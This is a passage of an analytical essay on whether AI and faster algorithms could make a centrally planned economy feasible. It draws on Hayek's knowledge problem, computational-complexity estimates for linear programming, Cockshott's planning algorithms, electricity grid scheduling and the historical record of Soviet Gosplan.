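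The hope that data could replace markets is older than current AI. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela's answer that such proposals are not fundamentally different from Lange and Lerner's. That comparison is fair to the claim that faster processing would be enough, but less fair to the claim that AI can turn local knowledge into data, since Lange left knowledge of production with the managers and had no method for recording it.

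### The interest in China

Some Chinese economists reportedly share Sandbu's hope. According to Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), a Russian state-media article from August 2026, The Economist had reported that Chinese economists, some with links to state planning, were seriously considering AI as a cure for the shortages of the Soviet system. The article doesn't name these economists or describe their proposals, so it is evidence only of their interest.

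In the early 1980s, Soviet planners arranged for mass production of cheap tinned seaweed, the kind of mistake that supporters of AI planning hope to avoid. Hardly anyone wanted it, and shops stacked the tins in pyramids. An AI might well have forecast this and prevented the mistake the first time. But planners repeated it even with the tins in plain view, because they had no reason to respond to unsold goods. A shop that had to pay for its stock would have stopped ordering seaweed.

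Other economists in China are more cautious. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning because it improves prediction, monitoring and logistics. But Zou thinks that such planning works best inside a competitive market with prices, and that AI should assist human discovery without replacing it.

The former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis describes a different source of enthusiasm in Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*. The Chinese Marxists he has met expect robots to reduce the labour needed for most goods to almost nothing, so that goods become abundant and very cheap. Even if they are right, this doesn't answer Hayek. Somebody still has to decide what the robots should make, because goods can be abundant without being wanted, as tinned seaweed was in the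 Soviet Union.

### Who decides what to record

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* challenges the idea that local knowledge can be codified. It describes a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She notices his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since they last met, but she experiences these as a single impression and could not list its parts.

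The essay concedes that a model might learn to detect the same things from video and audio. Polanyi thought no theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, but there are now good self-driving cars. The essay's deeper objection is that somebody has to choose what to record. A bank might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but not the handshake or the pauses. A system that learns from the data inherits the judgement of the people who chose what mattered and, according to the essay, can never fully escape it.

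All data are selected, but this proves less than the essay claims, because the bank manager also selects what she notices and remembers. The recorded facts only need to be good enough for the decision, and the bank can test this by comparing the system's predictions with hers. A system can also detect that its records lack something important. If loans that look equally safe on paper fail four times as often in one town as in another, something about that town is missing from the data, and the bank can send someone to look. Repeated bad predictions give a slower warning than the manager's unease, but they count against the essay's claim that only a person in the situation, with something at stake, can recognise when the existing categories have stopped working.

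Even then, a lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. The system's predictions can become more accurate for the kind of people the bank lends to while the bank still knows little about everyone else, unless it sometimes lends to people it expects to default. The bank manager has the same problem, but it is more serious for a single planner, because no rival bank can lend to the people the planner turns away.

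The essay's strongest example is the Walkman, the portable tape player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had seen people carry large stereos to the beach and launched the Walkman anyway. The essay concludes that asking people what they wanted could never have led to the Walkman, since they came to want it partly because it existed.

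Morita's idea for the Walkman began with something he saw, and an AI that watched people at the beach might have had the same idea. Neither could have had the sales figures in advance. Morita also overruled the rest of his company, so within Sony, central authority prevailed over dispersed opinion. The example supports having many independent firms, each able to back its own guess, but it does not show that a machine couldn't guess well.

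One reader commented below the essay that it holds planning to too high a standard, since unlimited planning may be impossible but far more planning than today is possible. This seems right as a defence of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who predict only that more decisions will move to the centre. The essay's high standard is appropriate against Sandbu, who wants to replace the market.

### Spreading the AI instead of collecting the knowledge

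Thinking Machines expects a centralised AI to face Hayek's problem. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026), the company argues that the know-how of shopkeepers and chefs changes constantly with experience, so no database can hold it for long. The company applies Hayek's conclusion to the design of AI and would rather have many different AIs, each shaped by the people who use it.

The company makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where AI can advance quickly without human help. Both have fixed, easily stated goals and no hidden facts; in chess, for example, the whole board is visible. These two conditions are a useful test for other tasks. Building a power station has a fairly clear goal, but the ground under the site and the reliability of the welders are hidden until somebody checks.

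The company's own products weaken its argument, however. It sells tools that let a business train a model on its own knowledge, and in the same month it released Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), a model that customers can download and customise. If a restaurant trains such a model on how its chef works, part of the chef's know-how is now in a file that the restaurant can copy or sell. That is codification. Whether the file stays in the restaurant or goes to a head office depends on who owns it, which is the question Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model was built to study. (Both sides have commercial ties here, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's presentation of the paper listed Hitzig's affiliation as OpenAI.)

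The company can reply that the file soon goes out of date, because a chef who changes the menu every week produces new knowledge every week. But the kitchen can also send an update every week, and if the restaurant's own model can keep learning from the chef, so can a central model that receives the same recordings. The company's objection is sound for AI that its makers train once and rarely update. For an AI that keeps learning from many places, the remaining difficulty is getting the recordings, which depends on whether the chef agrees to make them.

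### Who would hold the power

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu accepts for the sake of argument that AI might do all the calculation and data collection that markets do, though he calls this "a very big if". He still rejects what he calls AI socialism, because it would concentrate power in a central authority. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible.

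This objection would hold for any AI, and it would be more pressing for a more capable planner, because good information makes a planner with harmful aims more dangerous. But it is a reason to fear central plans, not to expect them to fail. The planners set out to seize the grain, and they largely succeeded.

Acemoglu also argues that AI can't handle dispersed knowledge, citing Hayek's claim that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". This argument is less convincing, because by "statistics" Hayek meant totals, and planners no longer have to rely on those.

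Acemoglu thinks AI poses a deeper challenge to Hayek inside market economies. Hayek expected markets to use many people's separate knowledge, but a few large companies lead the development of AI, and a large share of humanity may come to get its information from the same model. If a hundred canneries each guess how long a tin shortage will last, some will guess too high and others too low, and the price of tin will reflect all their opinions. But if they all ask the same model and it is wrong, they may all scrap their tinning machines in the same month, even though no planner has ordered them to. Acemoglu concludes that people who want to keep decisions decentralised may now need regulation to do it, which is the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from Hayek.

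## How large the planning calculation is and whether computers can now do it

Even if AI had turned all the relevant knowledge into data and everyone reported honestly, the planner would still have to calculate the plan. Whether a computer can do this depends on how many quantities the planner has to choose and how fast the computation grows with that number.

Most estimates start from a figure given by the economist Alec Nove. He wrote that in 1983 the Soviet Union had 12 million identifiably different products, counting each type of ball bearing, design of cloth and size of brown shoe separately. It also had nearly 50,000 industrial establishments.

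### From 12 million variables to 12 billion

In 2012, Shalizi wrote that a good commercial program could solve a linear programming problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Gosplan's problem would have been much larger, because the plan would have had to treat a winter coat in Smolensk and an identical coat in Moscow as two variables to account for the transport between the cities. With 1,000 locations, 12 million products become 12 billion variables.

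Shalizi used the best guarantee then available for the number of steps such a problem needs. It is proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of variables, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If constraints multiply as fast as variables, the time grows as n^3.5. A thousand times as many variables then take about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could solve the problem with 12 million variables in one second. The problem with 12 billion would take it 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

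Settling for a rougher plan saves little time, because the formula contains only the logarithm of the error. A plan within a millionth of the best takes about three times as long as one within a hundredth. The planner can't easily split the problem into independent pieces either, since almost every workplace draws on the same limited supply of labour.

### Faster mathematics

The best general methods for linear programming spend much of their time on operations equivalent to multiplying large tables of numbers, so a faster way to multiply tables makes planning faster too. Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, showed that the time grows roughly as the largest of three terms:

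n^ω, n^(2.5 − α/2) and n^(2 + 1/6).

The first exponent, ω, describes how the time to multiply two n-by-n tables grows with n. The method taught in schools gives ω = 3. The second exponent, α, describes how wide a narrow table can be before multiplying by it takes much longer than writing down the answer. In 2018 the best known values were about 2.37 for ω and 0.31 for α. With those values, the first term was the largest, and Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years would have fallen to about five months.

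Progress after that was slow. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used an AI system to help lower the bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. This would shorten the five-month calculation by about four hours. In October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that there is a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, gave their own version of the proof and showed that α is at least 1/2. With these values, the first two terms both become n^2.25 and the third stays smaller, so the calculation would take 65 days instead of five months.

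Faster multiplication may not reduce the exponent any further. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint arguing that ω is exactly 9/4, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked only part of the proof. If the proof holds, any faster method for planning would have to avoid multiplying general tables.

A plan for a year also has to distinguish goods by date, since bread baked in March won't be edible in June. The table's last column therefore gives each product a separate variable for each of 52 weeks. Every row uses the same baseline speed of handling 12 million variables in one second.

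| How the time grows | 12 billion variables | 624 billion variables |
|---|---|---|
| n^3.5 | 1,000 years | 1 billion years |
| n^2.37 | 5 months | 4,800 years |
| n^2.25 | 65 days | 1,300 years |
| n | 17 minutes | 14 hours |

The last row is close to the best any method could do, because a computer has to at least read the data. The difference between the last two rows matters far more than all the progress on ω. If computing time grows as n^2.25, adding the weeks again makes the calculation take more than a thousand years.

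These figures are uncertain. The starting time of one second was a generous guess. If it were three minutes, the 65 days would become about 32 years. The exponents also come from guarantees about how running time grows as problems become very large, and commercial programs may do better or worse than that on a particular problem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October proofs, notes that the proof for 9/4 gives "no competitive finite matrix size", meaning that it does not identify any size of table for which the new method would beat existing ones. A planner therefore could not use it to get an answer in 65 days.

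The number of variables is also uncertain. The figure of twelve billion includes every product in every location, but a specialised ball bearing may have only five users. However, a plan that includes a choice of routes between locations needs many more variables. Planning a single project, such as building a power station, would take far fewer variables than either count, and ordinary software might already be able to do it.

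Another result from November 2026 is probably less important for planning than it sounds. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints, while the guarantees for earlier methods also depended on how many digits the data had. This settled a famous question, but long numbers were already little trouble for planners, who rarely know a factory's coal consumption to more than a few digits.

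Shalizi still thought in April 2025 that size was a basic obstacle. In every version of the planning problem that Shalizi knew of, including those listed in the notebook *Planned Economies* (2021), computing time grows faster than the number of variables, n. If it grows as n^2.25, planning two equal regions together takes nearly five times as long as planning one, while planning them separately takes twice as long. Shalizi was tempted to conclude that planning has a natural size, but held back because this comparison includes the extra computing time of planning regions together and leaves out the benefits.

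### Tables that are mostly zeros

An enormous running time may only reflect a bad method. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) return to Engelhardt's 2013 estimate that the world's top 500 supercomputers together would need about 10.5 quintillion years to work out how to distribute 80,000 kinds of goods among six billion consumers. The economist Allin Cottrell replied in 2021 that Engelhardt's method scaled badly and was not valid for the problem. Cottrell offered a method based on repeated approximation that could run on a single machine.

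Cottrell had long worked with the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who made the best-known case that computers can plan an economy. Cockshott's 1990 paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* starts from the fact that most products use few others directly. Bread needs flour, yeast and an oven, but no ball bearings or shoes. For 12 million products, a full table of how much of each is used directly to make every product has 144 trillion entries. If each product has about 100 direct inputs, only 1.2 billion entries are not zero, and a computer can store and use those alone.

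Repeated approximation works well on such tables. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and the planner wants 100 tonnes of each left over for other uses. The first guess is 100 tonnes of each. But making 100 tonnes of steel uses 50 tonnes of coal, and making 100 tonnes of coal uses 10 tonnes of steel, so the second guess is 150 tonnes of coal and 110 of steel. Repeating the correction gives 155 and 115, then 157.5 and 115.5. The exact answer is about 157.9 and 115.8, so three corrections bring both figures within half a tonne of it.

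Cockshott's own procedure, the Harmony algorithm, also deals with limited stocks. The planner supplies a target for each product, and the computer gives each industry a score based on how close its output comes. Falling short costs the square of the shortfall, so missing a target by 20 per cent costs 0.04 and missing it by 40 per cent costs 0.16. Exceeding a target earns a small reward. The computer then tries to raise the total score:

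1. It divides the available stocks among the industries that use them, at random.
2. It finds the input that limits each industry. If a bakery has flour for 100 loaves but yeast for only 60, the computer moves the spare flour to a common reserve.
3. It gives stocks from the reserve to the industries with the lowest scores.
4. It cuts back the industries with above-average scores and puts the stocks this frees into the reserve.
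5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the total score hardly improves.

The calculation finishes before any flour or yeast moves in the real economy. The first version of the program tended to leave some stocks unused, so Cockshott fixed this by initially setting every industry's target a little too high. In a test where the average score should have been zero, the program reached −0.0089. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries in tests with 30 to about 3,700 of them. The largest run took just over 320 seconds on a computer that performed fewer than a million calculations a second. Cockshott reasoned that a supercomputer thousands of times faster could balance a plan for all 12 million of Nove's products in about the same time.

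The test economies were randomly generated, though, and may have been easier or harder to plan than a real one. Cockshott also assumed that each product had only one method of production, with inputs in fixed proportions. Shalizi objected that this removes the hard part of planning, which is choosing among methods, as Kantorovich had to do at the plywood trust. Shalizi called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that adding up the inputs was the difficult step.

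This criticism is a little unfair to the Harmony algorithm, because dividing scarce stocks among industries takes more than addition. But the objection about methods of production is right. In *How Feasible are Jack Ma's Proposals for Computerized Planning?*, Cockshott (2019) extended the algorithm to plans covering several years and compared it with an ordinary linear programming package. The package's running time grew too quickly for very detailed plans, while Harmony's grew much more slowly. Harmony is therefore useful for balancing a plan, but the comparison doesn't show that it can choose well among a hundred ways of making cement.

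Repeated approximation can also solve full linear programs, which include the choice of production methods. First-order algorithms start with a rough plan and rough shadow prices. In each round, they raise the price of any resource the plan overuses and lower the price of any it leaves idle. They then expand activities whose products are worth more than their inputs and cut back the rest. This procedure is close to Lange's trial and error, but it runs inside a computer.

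Each round is mostly simple multiplications that skip the zeros, so it suits GPUs, chips that perform many such operations at once. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes GPUs among the main modern advances in the field. In 2012 Shalizi doubted that parallel computing would help much unless the table had a special structure, but this is less of a problem with first-order methods.

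In a rough calculation for 12 billion variables, with 100 non-zero entries for each, the table has 1.2 trillion entries. At 16 bytes each, they fill about 19 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip can read its whole memory in a thirtieth of a second and each round reads the table twice, 100,000 rounds take just under two hours, plus the time the chips spend exchanging results. The number of rounds is doubtful, because difficult problems can need far more. Still, the calculation suggests that a thousand years is a poor guide to what a large data centre could do with good data.

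### All-or-nothing choices

The solution to a linear program may include four fifths of a cement works. The planner can prevent this by requiring some quantities to be whole numbers, but that makes the problem much harder. Choosing which of fifty possible projects to build, for example, means choosing among more than a quadrillion combinations. Fixed costs cause the same difficulty because they also involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to run a flight to Novosibirsk.

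Problems like this are usually NP-complete. Checking that a proposed plan stays within the budget and reaches a given value is quick, but nobody has found a method that quickly finds such a plan in every case. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Fortnow wrote in October 2026 that none of OpenAI's new results had brought an answer closer.

This hardness applies to the worst cases, which a planner may never encounter. Suppose a planner has 10 million roubles to spend on three possible projects.

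| Project | Cost (million roubles) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 6 | 9 |
| Cement works | 5 | 7 |
| Port | 4 | 5 |

If the planner could build fractions of projects, the best choice would be the dam and four fifths of the cement works, worth 9 + 5.6 = 14.6. Linear programming finds this quickly. No plan made of whole projects can be worth more, because allowing fractions doesn't rule out any of those plans. The dam and the port together cost exactly 10 million and are worth 14, so the planner knows without looking at any other plan that this one is within 0.6 of the best. It is the best, because the projects' values are all whole numbers and a better plan would have to be worth at least 15.

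Programs for larger problems use the same idea. They track the best plan found so far and a limit that no plan can exceed, and split the problem into smaller ones to narrow the gap between them. They may never prove that they have found the best plan for a country's railways, but if they find one within 1 per cent of the limit, the remaining gap probably matters less than errors in the data.

Fortnow (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, writes that good tools can now often solve or closely approximate practical NP-complete problems, so NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real problems that would need P to equal NP for us to solve them.

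AI can help by designing methods for particular kinds of problem. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models a plain description of problems in managing inventory, scheduling queues and choosing which products to offer. The strongest model matched or beat the best existing method in almost every case, even when it had to write its method before seeing the cases. These problems came with clear goals and complete descriptions, which this section assumes the planner also has.

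A second result from November 2026 shows how much the worst case can differ from ordinary practice. The simplex method, an old and still common way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the set of possible plans. OpenAI proved that in some problems even the shortest route between two corners is too long for this to be fast. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts relays an AI's estimate that the smallest such example has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a 1 followed by ten quintillion zeros. Real simplex programs adjust the problem's limits slightly as they run, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that versions which do this are fast.

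### Markets face hard problems too

If the calculation is too hard for any computer, a market can't do it either. Cockshott, like Lange, regarded the market as a slow computer whose steps can take months or years. Having millions of people thinking at once multiplies a market's computing power, but doesn't change how fast the calculation grows with the size of the economy.

Computer scientists have shown that equilibrium prices, at which supply equals demand for every good, are hard to find in general. Fast methods exist for some simple economies. For others, including some where every good is divisible, finding the prices is as hard as any problem in a large family that most experts believe has no fast general solution. When goods are indivisible, suitable prices may not exist at all, as with the motor and the pump. Computational difficulty is therefore an objection to the claim that markets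 always reach equilibrium quickly, as well as to the claim that planners can always find the best plan.

A planning board would save little work by computing only the prices and leaving managers to choose quantities. According to Shalizi, the known methods for computing the best prices take as long as those for computing the best plan.

Markets might get close to an equilibrium more quickly without first finding one set of prices for everyone. Shalizi describes a result by Rob Axtell, who studied people trading in pairs at whatever prices they agree on. They get within a small error ε of an equilibrium in a time that grows as n² log(1/ε). In 2012, the time for central methods grew as n^3.5. If a problem takes one second by either method, one with a thousand times as many variables would take 12 days by trading in pairs and a thousand years by those central methods. A central method whose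 time grows as n^2.25 would take 65 days.

However, the traders don't arrive at the same result as the central calculation, because their result depends on who meets whom first. A farmer who sells a horse cheaply on Monday, before meeting a keener buyer on Tuesday, has less to spend for the rest of the week, which affects later prices. Even when no two people still want to trade, many of them may be left with an arrangement they would have voted against. A planner with perfect data could also simulate such trades on a computer, try a thousand orders of meeting and choose the result it preferred. Axtell's finding is therefore evidence that decentralised methods can be fast, but not that only a market can use them.

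### Scheduling power stations

Electricity grid operators already do this kind of central calculation every day. Pirrong describes on Streetwise Professor how regional operators in the United States collect offers from power station owners and bids from buyers, which can vary by place and hour, and sometimes by five- or fifteen-minute interval. The operator enters them into a program that allows for all-or-nothing choices and calculates which stations will run and how much each will produce. The operator then updates the schedule as conditions change. Pirrong, a critic of planning, says this resembles Lange and Lerner's market socialism in crucial ways.

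In an invented example, a town needs 80 megawatts, and either of two stations could supply it. Station A charges $20 per megawatt-hour but costs $3,000 to start. Station B charges $30 and costs nothing to start. For two hours of demand, A would cost $6,200 ($3,200 for power plus $3,000 to start) and B would cost $4,800, so the program runs B. For five hours, A would cost $11,000 and B $12,000, so it runs A. Because the cheaper station depends on how long the demand lasts, the program can't choose well by treating each hour separately.

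Prices alone would not produce this schedule. When A is running, one more megawatt-hour costs $20, so that is the shadow price of electricity. At this price, A earns $8,000 over the five hours, which covers its running costs but not the $3,000 for starting up, so its owner would do better to keep it shut. American grid operators therefore pay owners extra when the price doesn't cover the costs of a station they have ordered to run.

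The operator does the calculation centrally, but the owners supply the information. Each owner has bought fuel and spare parts at market prices, knows what a cold start does to the boiler, and reduces all this to a few numbers in an offer. The operator doesn't need to know that A's boiler is old or how its engineers start it. The goal is also unusually clear, since everyone wants the same product at the lowest cost.

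The owner can still misstate the numbers. In the five-hour case, A's owner could claim that starting up costs $3,900. The total would then be $11,900, still less than B's $12,000, so the program would choose A and the operator would pay $900 too much.

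## What the record of Gosplan shows

For the 1981 annual plan, Gosplan had more than 2,000 material balances, tables that each set the planned sources of one good against its planned uses. Kushnirsky, who worked at a Gosplan research institute for almost 14 years, gives this figure in *Soviet Planning* (1982). The number of balances had risen sharply as the leadership centralised control over materials. Even so, Gosplan never tried to plan 12 million products separately, and ministries, supply agencies and factories had to plan the rest themselves.

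### How officials made a plan for one year

Markevich and Gregory reconstructed the timetable of the 1930s from government and ministry files:

1. In June and July, Gosplan and the political leadership set a few draft targets for the whole economy. By October they had a longer list for each ministry and republic.
2. Each ministry divided its targets among its main administrations, which each ran a group of factories. The administrations and factories replied with what they thought they could make and what they would need.
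3. From October to December, Gosplan and the finance ministry bargained with the ministries over both.
4. Around New Year, the government approved the national plan.
5. From January to March, the administrations met their factories to settle the main targets. They formally confirmed each factory's plan later.

The plan year began on 1 January, but factories spent months working to an unfinished plan. In 1937, most metals factories got final approval in August or September. By mid-September 1938, the ministry of heavy industry had approved only 71.5 per cent of its factories' plans for that year. Quarterly plans did more to guide daily work, but they were late too. One large steelworks learned only three weeks into the quarter how many metal spikes to make.

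Factories kept going by signing provisional agreements with their administrations about what they would make. Markevich and Gregory point out that public universities also start many years without an approved budget, and that lateness alone does not prove an economy is unplanned. But late plans left factories with provisional targets, which superiors could change at almost any time.

Ministries and factories also drafted much of the plan. Gosplan employed about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, while each ministry had between 1,000 and 8,000. Factories often drafted the orders that their administrations then signed, and ministries did the same for Gosplan.

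Kushnirsky's team tried to speed up preparation of the national plan with a chart of every step, which listed more than 5,000 operations. The Ukrainian branch of Gosplan tested the chart and gradually fell behind its schedule. Although the branch certified the experiment as a success, it never used such a chart again.

### Working one balance

To fill in the balance for coal, planners multiplied each industry's draft output by a norm, the amount of coal it could use per unit of product. For consumers, they started from what shops had received the year before. If planned uses exceeded planned sources, they had to cut the uses or find more coal, and either change could upset other balances.

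Suppose again that making a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal and making a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. Builders need 100 tonnes of steel and households need 50 tonnes of coal. The planners start by ordering these amounts, and in each round they add what the previous round's orders would use up.

| Round | Steel ordered | Coal ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 105 | 100 |
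| 2 | 110 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 105 |
| Exact answer | 110.5 | 105.3 |

If the planners stop after round 1, the steelworks needs 52.5 tonnes of coal to make its 105 tonnes of steel. That leaves 47.5 tonnes for households, 2.5 too few. The mines use 10 tonnes of steel, so the builders get 95.

Protecting the households leaves the builders with less steel. If households get their full 50 tonnes of coal, the steelworks has only 50 and makes 100 tonnes of steel. The mines still take 10, leaving 90 for the builders. The shortage of 2.5 tonnes of coal reduces the builders' supply by another 5 tonnes of steel and further delays their buildings.

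Soviet planners typically corrected the orders to a product's direct suppliers but not to the suppliers' own suppliers, according to Said's *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), which draws largely on a 1973 book by the economist Michael Ellman. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) repeats an example from Alec Nove about a decision to produce more oil in Siberia. The oil industry needs more machinery and roads, the makers of those need more materials, and the planners could not follow all the effects.

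In 1959 the American economist Herbert Levine described how planners avoided starting such chains. They kept the output targets and either told factories to use less of whatever was short or took it from low-priority users. In the example, they could lower the coal norm for steel from 0.5 to 0.476. The 50 tonnes of coal left after supplying households would then be enough, on paper, for 105 tonnes of steel. The planners might not know whether the furnaces could run on so little coal.

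People with adding machines could do the arithmetic for 2,000 balances. If each product used 100 of the others, one round of calculation would take 200,000 multiplications. At one a minute, 100 clerks working eight hours a day would finish in just over four days. For 12 million products, the same clerks would need about 68 years. A shortage of computing power therefore better explains why the plan was so coarse than why it was late. Planning took months mostly because planners had to get people to supply figures and agree to them.

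Coarse plans caused shortages. According to Said, steel tubes came in thousands of types, but planners balanced only the total tonnage of a few broad classes. The tonnages matched, but thin tubes were always scarce because targets in tonnes favoured thick ones. Targets for glass favoured thick panes for the same reason. Planners also left many minor goods out of the balances, and factories could stand idle for months because they lacked one of them.

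Kushnirsky describes a related problem in the late 1970s. The production plan set physical targets for about 40 per cent of manufactured goods, while the plan for distributing materials had to cover a much longer list that nobody had settled yet. Factories often received whatever was available instead of what they needed, so they used more material and made worse products.

### Plans that changed during the year

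Stalin wrote that any plan was only "a first approximation", which officials should improve while carrying it out. It was sensible to let officials alter a plan after a flood or a breakdown, but many different superiors could alter a factory's plan without altering its suppliers' plans to match.

Midway through the second quarter of 1937, for example, the metals administration raised the Dzerzhinsky steelworks' target for that quarter by 30 per cent. At the rates in the worked balance, every extra tonne of steel needs half a tonne of coal, which the mines might have had no orders to dig. A tin factory had its target for one quarter raised twice, and its director protested that the increases broke earlier agreements. In 1946, the aviation minister complained that work on a quarterly plan began 45 days before the quarter and ended halfway through it. He said that having one plan would be better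 than changing it twenty times.

Eugène Zaleski compared Soviet plans with their results from 1928 to 1952 and concluded that the Soviet economy was not really planned. After adopting a plan, officials allocated resources case by case, a practice he called resource management. The economist Raymond Powell argued in 1977 that such a system could still work tolerably, because officials could learn where to send materials from complaints and visible shortages, much as they could from prices.

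Markevich and Gregory doubt that officials could do this well. Each plan brought thousands of petitions for lower targets or more supplies. In 1935, the Gorky region asked to cut its timber target from 25 to 23 million cubic metres, a tiny share of national output. The head of Gosplan, the timber minister and other senior officials met in Moscow to consider it. They refused, but gave the region 50 more tractors. Officials couldn't give most requests this much attention, and the minister who pressed hardest for steel did not necessarily need it most.

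Some changes came from the top leadership and had little to do with new information. The encyclopedia entry *Five-Year Plan* describes how successive drafts of the First Five-Year Plan, which began in 1928, raised its targets. In 1930, after adopting the plan, the leaders raised some targets again and decided to complete it in four years.

*Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan* starts from a table of what each branch of the economy used of the others' products in 1927/28, tests whether the economy could have met the plan's targets, and finds them overambitious. Planners at the time had doubts too, but expressing them was dangerous. *Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* quotes the Gosplan economist Stanislav Strumilin's joke that his colleagues would rather "stand for higher tempos" than sit in prison for lower ones. Strumilin lost his own post at Gosplan in 1930.

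### Kantorovich's cutting plans

Kantorovich's (1939) booklet on linear programming dealt with several everyday industrial problems besides the plywood trust's, including making the best use of machinery, choosing fuels and reducing scrap.

In an invented example of the scrap problem, a plant has to cut 10-metre steel bars into 60 pieces of 4 metres and 60 of 3 metres. If it cuts each size from separate bars, it gets two long pieces from a bar and wastes 2 metres, or three short ones and wastes 1, so it needs 50 bars. But one long piece and two short ones use up a bar exactly. Cutting 30 bars this way gives all 60 short pieces and half of the long ones, and another 15 bars give the rest. This takes only 45 bars and reduces the scrap from 80 metres to 30.

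This improvement could get a Soviet plant into trouble because the plan set targets for delivering scrap, which steelworks melted down. The Russian news site NeMoskva (2026) describes a railcar plant that used better cutting plans in 1949 and saved 4 per cent of its metal. It then missed its scrap target and nearly lost its bonus. Its superiors told it to save another 4 per cent the following year, which would have meant using 101 per cent of the metal. The story is a late retelling and may be embellished, but it fits the evidence about targets from archives and emigrants. Although the plant had the mathematics it needed, its superiors had no way to recognise that less scrap was a good result.

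The labour theory of value was another obstacle. Kantorovich's method produced shadow prices, which he called "resolving multipliers" (work reassessed in Gardner 1990). These prices gave scarce machines and land a value of their own, while Marx's theory traced value to labour alone. Kantorovich's main book on the subject did not appear until 1959.

By the late 1960s, economists known as the optimal planners were applying linear programming to whole industries. Said describes a steel problem with about 60,000 customers, 10,000 product types and 500 producers, some much better than others at making particular types. The planners used linear programming to decide which producer should make what, and it improved efficiency modestly.

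The optimal planners had less success when their results threatened somebody. Their calculations showed that some cement works were too inefficient or too far from their customers to keep open, but political leaders kept them open. The planners also had to maximise value at official prices, so even a correct calculation could lead to the wrong mix of goods.

### The network the Soviet Union did not build

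In 1962, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to help allocate resources. It would have linked factories to regional centres and a main centre in Moscow. Cosmos Institute puts the cost at more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Glushkov argued that the network would pay for itself several times over, but the authorities would not spend so much.

Cost may have been only part of the reason. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), gives more weight to rivalry between government bodies. The finance ministry and the statistical administration each stood to lose influence if another agency controlled the country's economic data. Ministries and factories got many separate computer systems instead of one network, and these systems often could not exchange data.

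The network would have carried reports faster and let Gosplan keep many more balances. It could also have exposed some lies, because a central computer could have compared what one factory reported sending with what another reported receiving. But in the fraud at Ovruch, the seller and the buyer both had papers for the same nonexistent potatoes, so their records would have matched.

### The computers Gosplan did install

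Gosplan began its own computing project, the Automatic System of Planning Calculations (ASPR), in the late 1960s. Hundreds of organisations worked on it, and it eventually had more than fifty parts, covering subjects such as investment, labour and the distribution of materials. Its supporters promised that optimisation would replace most ordinary planning calculations.

Kushnirsky reviewed some of the project's documents in the 1970s and thought them very poor. The head of the unit organising the project eventually admitted that 90 per cent of the work for an annual plan would consist of direct calculation, which meant using computers to do the same calculations as before. The system's chief designer conceded that it had no common database and that staff still had to process some data by hand when moving it between computers.

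The programmers had little freedom to do better because Gosplan would pay only for methods that fitted its existing procedures. It would have had no use for a program that replaced rationing with something like a market. The programmers also struggled to copy what planners did. According to Kushnirsky, planners relied on experience and personal contacts to reconcile different parts of the plan, and nobody had turned their methods into written rules. Hayek's argument about unspoken knowledge therefore applied inside the planning office as well as in the factories.

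The project gave Gosplan more data on how much material each product should take. It also led planners to collect some information directly from factories, because they wanted more reliable figures than the ministries supplied. These changes strengthened central control, but the project did not produce a plan optimised as a whole.

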